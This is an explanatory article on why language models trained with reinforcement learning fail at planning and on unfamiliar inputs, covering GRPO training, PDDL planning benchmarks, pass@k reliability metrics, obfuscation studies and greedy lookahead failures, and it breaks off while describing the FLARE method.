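# Planning failures and brittleness on unexpected inputs in language models trained by reinforcement learning

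## How these models are trained, and what counts as planning or an unexpected input

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now train most capable models in two broad stages. The first, pretraining on trillions of tokens, gives the model its general knowledge and command of language. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Models trained this way solve competition mathematics problems, write working software and handle planning puzzles that no model could solve a few years ago. But they also lose track of long tasks, and they can fail when a problem is in a form unlike those they trained on.

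Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning itself contributes to planning failures and to brittleness on unexpected inputs. Much of the disagreement is about what a training step changes, what counts as a plan, and how to tell whether an input was new to a model.

### Pretraining and the reinforcement learning step

Pretraining uses next-token prediction, in which the model receives a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial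 Intelligence, describes a flagship model trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and then on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully chosen material.

Pretraining produces a base model. The model learns to predict the next token in existing text, without being trained to give correct answers or pursue goals. Much of that text shows people solving problems, so a base model solves some problems some of the time, and reinforcement learning starts from there. Many developers also use supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on worked examples of the behaviour they want, either before or after reinforcement learning. Pretraining takes most of the time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 of 56 days for its 32-billion-parameter model.

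The form of reinforcement learning that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker does the scoring. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes one example. In each training step, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, 512 in all. A rollout is one complete attempt, with the written reasoning and the final answer, and the 16 differ because sampling involves chance. A rule-based checker compared each final answer with the known one or, for programming tasks, ran the code against tests. A second reward went to rollouts that kept their reasoning inside designated tags, but no part of the reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. Over 10,400 steps, the model's success rate on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

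What happens to the model once the scores are in? Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write the update in a form that covers most of the algorithms in use:

new parameters = old parameters + η × the average over rollouts of Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the task, yᵢ is one rollout, π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model produces that rollout, and η is a small step size. The term ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make the rollout more probable. Next-token prediction uses the same quantity, but here the model itself generates the text. Aᵢ is the advantage. The update makes the rollout's tokens more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the magnitude of Aᵢ scales the update.

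One common way of choosing the advantage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier method, PPO, trained a second network of similar size to predict how well the model ought to be doing, as a baseline for comparison. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others on the same task. It takes the rollout's reward, subtracts the mean reward of the group, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

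Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose 4 rollouts out of 16 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 12 were correct, each correct rollout would get only +0.58, so training reinforces a correct rollout more strongly when fewer rollouts in its group are correct.

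Under this scheme, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a rollout starts with a mistake but recovers and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with the recovery. Training also discourages a good opening when the rollout makes an error on the last line. Some of this averages out over many rollouts, because good openings are more common in successful attempts, but the signal about any particular step is weak.

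When all the rollouts in a group score the same, the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The K2 Team discards such groups. The model therefore learns nothing from tasks it always solves or never solves. Davis and Recht say that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no clever version of the algorithm will make progress.

Training is more complicated when rollouts involve tools. The K2 Team used between 8 and 128 rollouts per task, depending on the domain, and updated the model only on the tokens it had generated, not on text from a search engine or a simulated customer. Some rewards were graded scores from another language model, because no simple rule can determine whether a spreadsheet is right or wrong. If a server crashed during a rollout, the team discarded the whole group of rollouts, because scoring the crash as a failure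 would have taught the model to avoid whatever it had been doing at the time.

### Plans

A plan is a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into one that meets the goal. The standard toy example is Blocksworld. Suppose block C sits on block A, while A and block B sit on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A hand can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. Three moves are enough: move C to the table, B onto C, and then A onto B.

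A natural approach is to achieve the two parts of the goal one at a time, but whichever is done first gets in the way of the other. If A goes onto B first, it has to come off again before B can go onto C. If B goes onto C while C is still on A, A ends up at the bottom of the stack. Avoiding this requires some thought about later steps.

Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL task has two files, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The domain file lists the kinds of object, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects. Putting a block down looks roughly like this:

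```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (on-table ?ob) (clear ?ob) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

In this notation, lifting a block and setting it down are separate actions, so the three moves above become six actions. A program can also check any plan written in this notation by simulating it step by step, which is why planning suits both automatic testing and RLVR.

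People use "planning" for at least three different tasks. One is finding any valid plan, which is easy in Blocksworld. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, describe putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up, which never takes more than two moves per block. A second task is finding a shortest plan. Gupta and Nau proved this NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the number of blocks grows. The difficulty comes from groups of blocks that stand in one another's way, where choosing the right block to move can free several at once instead of only the one moved.

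A plan can be valid but longer than necessary. In an example from *PlanBench* (2022), a test set for language models by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, GPT-4 had to put an orange block onto a red one. It used six actions when four would have been enough, because it also took the red block off a blue one unnecessarily. The plan was valid, so it passed the test of plan generation, but it would have failed *PlanBench*'s separate test for least-cost plans.

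Carrying out a known plan or recipe requires no search, but the model must keep accurate track of what has changed, sometimes over many steps. The largest Blocksworld tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set have 477 blocks, so the put-everything-on-the-table recipe could take up to 954 moves, or about 1,900 PDDL actions, and one mistake about where a block is can ruin the whole plan. They found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, often uses this recipe. Success on a huge Blocksworld task may therefore be stronger evidence that a model can carry out a long plan accurately than that it can work out what to do.

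Outside puzzles, the three jobs overlap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, meaning models that act through software tools, on 507 business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The simulated customer leaves facts out of the opening request and supplies them only if the agent asks. The agent therefore can't make a complete plan at the start and has to extend its plan as it learns more.

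### Unexpected inputs

An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was rare or absent in training. The term comes from statistics, where researchers treat the training data as draws from a probability distribution and ask whether a new case could plausibly have come from it. For language models, the term covers several different situations, and a model can handle one and fail at another.

The wording of a task can change while the task stays the same. In the three-block example, "stack", "table" and the other terms could be replaced with random strings or misleading real words. Valmeekam and colleagues tried both kinds of replacement. The resulting obfuscated task has the same structure, so every plan for the original still works after translation. The change doesn't affect a conventional planning program, because it never uses the meanings of the names.

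Blocksworld tasks also vary in size. Those in *PlanBench* have at most 5 blocks, while those used by Corrêa and colleagues have up to 477. The rules are the same, so someone who fully understood them with 5 blocks would need only patience to solve the larger tasks.

The environment can change too: the rules, the tools, or the form in which results come back. A hand that could hold two blocks would be a change of this kind. For agents a more common case is an unfamiliar harness, the software that presents tools to the model and returns their output. The K2 Team randomised tool names, parameter names and the phrasing of prompts during reinforcement learning to keep the model from fitting itself to one fixed surface. Unfamiliar harness formats still showed up as a gap afterwards, and the team added a round of supervised fine-tuning to deal with them. (A tool with a new name and an old function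 sits somewhere between new wording and a new environment. The border isn't sharp.)

Finally, a question may have no valid answer. No plan exists if the goal is to have A on B and also B on A, or if the goal mentions a block D when there is no such block. A short program can detect both faults in Blocksworld almost instantly. A language model should abstain, which means declining to answer or saying what is wrong or missing. These questions can look entirely familiar and be unusual only in that producing a plan is the wrong response. The K2 Team included abstention in its reinforcement learning, so such questions are not wholly new to its model.

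Applying any of these labels requires knowing what was in the training data, which companies don't publish for their commercial models. Even developers who release a model's weights often keep the data private. Ettinger and colleagues point out that this has damaged research on RLVR, because a model may have been trained on the test questions before the experiment began. Fully open models show what the unpublished data might contain. The pretraining data that the K2 Team published includes more than eight terabytes covering reasoning, planning and games, which anyone can search for Blocksworld.

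Writing new test tasks only partly ensures that they are unfamiliar to a model. Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks in eight planning domains and obfuscated them, but in its written reasoning Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly identified the underlying puzzle. It recognised Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, from its structure alone, and did the same with Blocksworld and two other domains. It never identified the other four. An obfuscated Blocksworld task therefore has new symbols but a familiar structure, so calling it out-of-distribution is partly a guess. A drop in score after a change to a task is good evidence that the change affects the model's performance, but weaker evidence that the model had never been trained on anything similar.

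### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Because sampling involves chance, a model doesn't simply pass or fail a task. It has a success rate p, the probability that a single rollout is correct, and this is also what pass@1 means. Two other measures describe what happens over several rollouts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are. If the rollouts are independent,

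pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model has a success rate of 0.7 on a task and is given five rollouts, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998 and its pass^5 is 0.7⁵ = 0.168. The model therefore looks nearly perfect if a paper reports pass@5 and quite unreliable if it reports pass^5.

Which measure matters depends on the use. For programming, tests can pick out the one attempt in five that works, so pass@5 fairly describes what the user gets. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where nobody can run the conversation five times and keep the best.

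Estimating these numbers takes a little care. The obvious method is to run n rollouts, count c successes and put c/n into the formula for pass@k. As *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) pointed out, that gives too low a figure on average. The usual remedy is to consider every possible choice of k rollouts from the n and ask what fraction contains at least one success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

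where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For pass^k the corresponding fraction is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of choices that contain only successes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a condition that is easy to forget with agents: earlier attempts must not alter the world for later ones. If the first rollout has already issued the refund, the second faces a different task.

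The formulas for a single task do not apply directly to averages over many tasks. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 business tasks 20 times. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B scored 51.70% on pass@1, 89.35% on pass@20 and 10.93% on pass^20. If every task had had a success rate of 0.517, pass@20 would have been practically 100% and pass^20 about two in a million. The real figures are less extreme because success rates differ between tasks. The model never succeeded on roughly a tenth of them, succeeded all 20 times on another tenth, and was inconsistent on the rest. Claude Opus 5 had the best pass@1, at 66.50%, and its pass^20 was 47.53%, so its successes were much more concentrated in tasks it could do every time. Reliability therefore has to be measured with repeated runs, because it cannot be calculated from a published average. Even for a single task, the formula is an idealisation,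 since repeated runs may not be independent, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes.

Pass@k at large k is also a rough gauge of what a model can do at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* to compare models before and after RLVR. They acknowledge that in mathematics a few hundred attempts give a model many chances to reach the right number through bad reasoning, and they check some of the solutions by hand. Pass@k can also miss abilities a model has. A model with a true success rate of 5% on a task will fail every one of 20 rollouts about 36% of the time, so a score of zero does not show that the task is beyond the model. Pass@k describes only the current model, and according to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), it neither predicts nor limits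 what the model could achieve after more training.

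## How well current models plan

For several years, the standard view was that language models could not plan. Much of the evidence came from *PlanBench* and the group behind it, led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University. The strongest evidence came from Mystery Blocksworld, the group's obfuscated version of Blocksworld, on which some early models solved no tasks. The group argued that models were recalling plans that looked roughly right, and that they had no internal model of the world to predict what an action would do.

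Progress was slow until developers began training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known model trained this way. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reported that o1 scored much higher on *PlanBench* than earlier models, though it was still far from solving all of it. The tasks were also small, with the Blocksworld problems in *PlanBench* needing at most 16 steps.

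### Language models against planning programs

Corrêa and colleagues have since run a much harder comparison. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. Each model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. The researchers compared the models with three conventional planners, which search through the states that actions can lead to. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

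Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, more than Scorpion Maidu (234), DecStar (227) or LAMA (204). GPT-5 solved 205 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 157. Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain the strongest planner and three of the models solved. Each model's second number is its score on obfuscated versions of the same tasks.

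| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 / 31 | 21 / 12 | 19 / 3 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 / 40 | 38 / 33 | 33 / 28 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with several robots | 21 | 25 / 18 | 10 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors in a lift | 45 | 36 / 35 | 35 / 28 | 27 / 14 |
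| Rovers | Coordinate vehicles exploring a planet | 31 | 16 / 15 | 14 / 10 | 9 / 5 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 / 14 | 15 / 7 | 10 / 0 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 / 44 | 45 / 38 | 38 / 34 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 / 34 | 27 / 21 | 16 / 9 |
| Total | | 234 | 245 / 231 | 205 / 152 | 157 / 93 |

Gemini's lead comes from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 53. Across the other six, the planner was ahead by 181 to 156. Repeating a pattern works well in both Childsnack and Spanner. A Spanner plan is mostly walking towards the gate, picking up spanners on the way and then tightening the nuts one by one, and a model that has this pattern can extend it to hundreds of spanners. A planner, by contrast, can waste a lot of time on equivalent ways of choosing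 among identical objects.

Gemini did worst in Rovers and Sokoban, solving 16 and 15 tasks out of 45 in each. In Rovers, up to 29 vehicles have to collect samples, take photographs and transmit data, and a plan has to divide these jobs among them. The planner LAMA solved 34 of the Rovers tasks. Sokoban was hard for the planners too, and none solved more than 22. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can ruin a plan many moves before the problem becomes apparent.

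The longest valid plan had 1,729 steps. GPT-5 wrote it for Miconic, where a task can have up to 470 passengers. This took impressive bookkeeping but probably little search, because taking the passengers one at a time always works and needs at most four actions each (go to the passenger, let them in, go to their floor, let them out). The plan was also longer than necessary, since LAMA solved all 45 Miconic tasks with plans of at most 1,438 steps.

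Gemini's 11-task lead could easily change on a second run, since there was only one attempt per task. The planners run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory just to run. Corrêa and colleagues say the planners use orders of magnitude less energy and time. A language model can also return an invalid plan, so someone has to check its output. For a task that is already in PDDL, a conventional planner is usually the sensible choice. Still, these results contradict the old claim that language models can't plan at all.

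### When the names mean nothing

Every model solved fewer tasks when obfuscation removed the meaningful names. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks to none. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning for the obfuscated tasks, even those it solved, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Simple recall of known domains is unlikely to explain why Gemini's loss was so small. Gemini recognised half of the domains despite the disguise (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport). If recognition were the main reason for the small loss, its score should have held steady in those four and dropped in the others. But it fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains Gemini identified and from 141 to 134 in the rest. Familiarity could still play a part, because training on similar tasks could help a model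 that never names the puzzle.

A more recent experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the names of actions and relations with meaningless tokens. Renaming leaves the structure of the tasks unchanged, so any change in the score had to come from the names. The share of valid plans was 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0%, respectively. With only 40 tasks, the small rise at the end is not meaningful. The 95% intervals run from 52% to 80% with the original names and from 26% to 55% with all names replaced. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold.

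The model was Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba released in 2024, before extended reasoning became standard. Even before the renaming, it failed a third of the tasks, though they had at most 8 blocks and needed at most 10 steps. Debnath and colleagues also found that it solved almost no tasks in Logistics, a package-delivery domain, even when the names were meaningful.

Debnath and colleagues also capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a smaller Alibaba model trained to reason at length, typically used 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem, or seven to ten times that cap.

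The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Qwen2.5-72B went from 27 solved tasks to 16, a loss of 41%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost the same proportion on much harder tasks. Both studies found that meaningful names help. Debnath and colleagues isolated the effect in an old model with a short answer limit, while Corrêa and colleagues found that it varies widely between models and was small in the best one they tested. The 27.5-point drop is therefore poor evidence of what a 2026 model would do.

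### Shortest plans

Both studies count any valid plan as a success. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest one. They designed Blocksworld tasks in which the planner has to dig certain target blocks out of existing towers and stack them into a new one. A formula gives the length of the shortest plan for most of these tasks:

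shortest length = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2 · (number of target blocks − 1)

The sum runs over the target blocks, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b. Moving each covering block to the table takes two PDDL actions. Putting each target in place also takes two, except for the bottom target, which stays where it is. One of the simplest tasks is to put block b3, which has seven blocks on top of it, onto block b16, which has three. Gemini found the shortest plan, which has 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 actions.

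Bohnet and colleagues ran four series of tasks of increasing size:

| What increased | Tasks | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the towers, with one target block | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Number of towers, with one target in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Height, number of towers and number of targets together | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Number of towers, with two targets in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

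In the first and third series, Gemini either found a shortest plan or failed completely. Its longest successful plan there had 619 actions. Some of its failed plans for large tasks had only 2 or 16 actions, when several hundred were necessary.

This is less remarkable than it would be for Blocksworld in general, where finding shortest plans is NP-hard. The NP-hardness proof relies on blocks that stand in one another's way, and most of these tasks exclude such cases by design. With at most one target in a tower, the planner can clear the towers in any order, and clearing each target and then stacking it yields a shortest plan. Gemini's reasoning grew in step with the plans, at about 47 tokens for each action in the shortest plan, as one would expect from a model following a simple procedure.

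The recipe doesn't give the shortest plan in the fourth series, where each tower holds two targets and some of them have to move straight to the new tower without being set down on the table. Gemini found the shortest plan for only 5 of the 50 tasks, and its other valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. So it can follow an efficient recipe over hundreds of steps, but it usually misses chances to save moves that depend on how the goals interact.

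Bohnet and colleagues also report that Gemini 3 Pro far outperformed conventional planners. LAMA stopped solving tasks well before Gemini did, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans failed on almost every task. But those planners had only 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, and the tasks have a simple structure that a general-purpose search doesn't exploit. Corrêa and colleagues judge that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans in general, and these results don't contradict that.

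The same study includes another check on the role of names. Bohnet and colleagues rewrote three of the series as abstract problems about nodes and edges, without blocks, towers or a table. Gemini solved 41 of those 124 tasks, compared with 43 in the original form. It solved some tasks in only one of the two forms, so success near the limit of its ability seems to depend partly on chance.

### Trips, shopping and schedules

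In everyday planning, unlike in these puzzles, the planner has to find out many of the facts, and the constraints compete for the same time and money. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests agents on 120 trips and 120 shopping lists. For a trip, the agent looks up trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, with up to 400 tool calls, and then writes an itinerary with costs and with times to the minute. Some constraints appear only in the databases, such as a flight with too few seats left or a main attraction that is closed on the day of the visit.

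The best model in the original test was GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. It met all the traveller's stated requirements on 83.3% of trips and averaged 88.5% for practical feasibility, but only 35.0% of its itineraries were fully correct. Most of the gap arises because a fully correct itinerary has to pass every check. The feasibility score has eight parts, such as opening hours and correct costs. If a model passed each part 88.5% of the time, independently, it would pass all eight only 38% of the time. Including the traveller's requirements lowers this to 31%.

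Errors need not be independent, though. On a later version of the leaderboard from Qwen (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had slightly lower component scores than GPT-5.2 (86.1% for feasibility and 80.3% for the traveller's requirements), yet 61.5% of its trips were fully correct. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer trips. This is much better for a traveller, but an average of component scores would not show it.

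Models planned trips much better when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's score fell from 35.0% to 0.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 22.7% to 6.7%. On the shopping lists, Opus 4.5 scored about the same with and without reasoning (45.0% and 45.8%). Zhang and colleagues found that even the best agents sometimes skipped a necessary lookup, and that they missed constraints hidden in the databases more often than those in the request. They also found that the agents were poor at checking a whole plan for consistency and going back to repair it.

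*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 conversations in which the traveller's needs change or bad weather and closures disrupt the trip. The models often lost track of earlier requirements as a conversation went on, and they tended to produce itineraries that were feasible but exhausting and a poor match for the traveller. That last judgement comes from language models playing the traveller, with people checking a sample of 50 cases, so it deserves less weight than the checks on opening hours and costs.

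Models can correctly judge that a trip is possible and still plan a poor route. In *LiveGeo* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash both scored 97.1% for judging whether a journey was feasible, but passed only about 19% to 21% of cases on most checks of the route itself. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max had more balanced scores. Kimi K3 used tools most sparingly but passed roughly 6% of cases on most route checks, so making few lookups did not indicate good planning.

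Scheduling problems don't require models to look anything up, because the problem statement contains all the facts. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, gave 13 models 1,132 scheduling problems in ordinary English and asked them for complete schedules without using tools. GPT-5.5 did best, producing valid schedules for 55.9% of the problems, but its results varied widely by problem type. It was nearly perfect on job-shop problems, in which each job passes through a series of machines in a fixed order. It solved 1 of 21 university timetables and 4% of the hardest project-scheduling problems, in which activities share limited resources. The number of constraints doesn't explain this difference, because the job-shop problems averaged about 700 and the timetables 157.

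The project-scheduling result is odd at first sight, because a valid schedule is easy to construct. Running the activities one at a time, in an order that respects which must come first, always works. It just takes much longer than necessary. The task also asks for a short schedule, and this requires overlapping activities while keeping track of several resources at every moment. GPT-5.5 may well have failed by attempting an efficient schedule and overbooking something. Sharma and Sharma used default settings, so more reasoning might have helped. (Wording mattered too: on a subset of 470 problems, varying the phrasing, theme and order of the constraints cut GPT-5.5's share of valid schedules from 84.0% to 61.5%.)

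Some valid schedules were poor. With plain wording, the median valid schedule from GPT-5.5 was 4.3% worse than the best known solution, but a few extremely inefficient schedules raised the mean to 747% worse.

### What remains weak

Current models plan well when a reliable procedure exists and the parts of the goal don't interfere much with each other. This is true of Spanner, Miconic, job-shop scheduling and most of the Blocksworld tasks, even when the tasks are very large. Models are weaker when a choice that looks fine on its own rules out something elsewhere in the plan. Such a choice could be a push in Sokoban, an hour spent at one museum or a worker assigned to one activity. Finding a shortest plan poses the same difficulty when the goals interact.

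*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in smaller models. It tested 11 open-weight models, none with more than 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 questions about planning tasks. Some questions concern single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. Others concern the whole task, either whether any series of actions could make a fact true or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. In the three-block puzzle with C on top of A, for example, every plan that moves A must first move C.

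Huang and colleagues then asked how many separate abilities they needed to explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a statistical model with two abilities that multiply:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are a question's difficulty on each, and σ converts the difference between each ability and its matching difficulty into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 0.19, and perfecting the first ability would raise it only to 0.2.

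The first ability corresponded to questions about single steps, and it improved with model size and with written reasoning. The second corresponded to questions about the whole task and barely improved with either. Huang and colleagues also gave the models files for recording visited states and dead ends. Of the eight models that could use this setup properly, seven showed no overall gain over ordinary reasoning. The evidence for exactly two abilities is moderate, since the two-ability model predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, against 84.7% for a single-ability model. It is also unclear whether the division persists in models as large as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

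Planning from pictures is another weak area, though it is improving quickly. In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models work step by step through puzzles such as rotating pipes until they connect, surrounding a moving cat and untangling ropes, with an image of the current state at each step. All 13 models scored lower on these puzzles than on questions about similar scenes. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy on the questions from 14.2% to 51.5%, but its success at planning only from 0.2% to 6.3%. Among OpenAI's large models, GPT-5.5 solved 8.0% of the planning puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol 19.8% and GPT-6 Astra 49.8%. Astra solved 71% of the puzzles that involve drawing a single line to separate colours, but only 21% of the rope puzzles.

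## Choosing the first steps without looking ahead

One explanation for failures like these is that a language model picks each step because it looks good at that moment, without working out what will follow. In the three-block puzzle, such a mistake early on adds only a couple of moves, but in Sokoban it can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

A policy is called greedy, or myopic, if it always takes the next step that looks best. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning in language models is greedy, and that agents therefore fail at long tasks even when each reasoning step seems sound.

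### Traps in a graph

Wang and colleagues tested this on questions whose answers lie in a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are people, places and things and whose links are the relations between them. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, an agent starts at the film, follows a link to the director and then another to the birthplace. The agent could see every link leaving its current node, and every graph contained a path to the answer, so any failure had to come from the agent's choice of links.

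For the main diagnosis, the researchers kept the language model (Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024), the agent software and the scoring of links the same, and varied only how the agent chose links. The single-step strategy takes the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far and extends them all. Lookahead simulates following each available link and then the best-scoring link after it, and chooses the first link of the path with the highest total score.

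The researchers also identified "myopic traps" at the first step. These are top-scoring links that lead somewhere much worse than an available alternative, either because the answer is no longer reachable or because the route to it is much longer.

The table gives accuracy on three standard sets of questions, averaged over four language models and two kinds of agent software. The last two columns show how often the agent chose a trap first and how often it still reached the answer after its first error. All figures are percentages.

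| Strategy | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Chose a trap first | Recovered after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 11.4 |
| Lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6 | 22.4 |

Beam search chose traps even more often than the single-step strategy, but partly made up for this by recovering twice as often. Accuracy fell as questions required more links, but more slowly with lookahead than with the other two strategies.

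In another test, Wang and colleagues chose the first link for the agent. All the strategies did about equally well when that link was correct, and all failed when it was a trap. The researchers give no figures for this test, and the failures are partly a matter of definition, since a link can count as a trap because it cuts off the answer. The result with a correct first link is more informative, because it suggests that most of the difference between the strategies arises at the first choice.

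These paths are short, however. WebQSP questions mostly need one or two links and CWQ questions two to four, so the first link is a large part of the plan, and looking two steps ahead is often enough to see the answer. The experiment is good evidence that greedy first choices hurt performance in these graphs, but much weaker evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps.

### When one step of lookahead is enough

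Wang and colleagues also prove three propositions about greedy choice, all of which can be illustrated with one small example. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A has a score of 0.6 and leads to a dead end. Action B has a score of 0.4 and earns nothing itself, but the next action after it earns a reward of 10. A greedy agent takes A because its score is higher, and earns nothing. The first proposition is that there is no limit to how much reward a greedy policy can miss, since the reward after B could just as well be 10,000.

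Second, a wider beam doesn't remove the problem. A beam of two would keep both A and B, but another dead end with a score of 0.6 would push B out before the search reached the reward. Eight such dead ends would push B out of a beam of eight. For any fixed width, there is some task on which beam search discards the best path at the first step.

According to the third proposition, a single step of lookahead can make the difference between the worst result and the best. An agent that simulates one step beyond its choice gets these totals:

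A: 0 + 0 = 0

B: 0 + 10 = 10

The agent takes B. But if the reward comes one step later, so that B leads to an empty corridor with the 10 at the far end, both totals are 0. The agent then uses the original scores to break the tie and takes A again. It would have to look two steps beyond its choice to find the reward.

An appendix extends this to longer tasks. If an agent looks at k actions in total, counting the one it is choosing, and the task lasts H steps, then in the worst case it loses at least

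R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. With 21 steps, a lookahead of three actions and rewards of 10, the agent misses five rewards, or 50 in total.

These are all worst-case results. The proof for greedy choice takes the scores as given and constructs a task on which they fail, and the appendix does the same for lookahead of any fixed depth. The propositions show that greedy choice can fail badly, but not how often real tasks resemble the constructed ones.

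### FLARE

Wang and colleagues' remedy is FLARE (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation), which wraps a language model in a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Before each action, it works as follows:

1. The language model proposes up to eight actions to consider.
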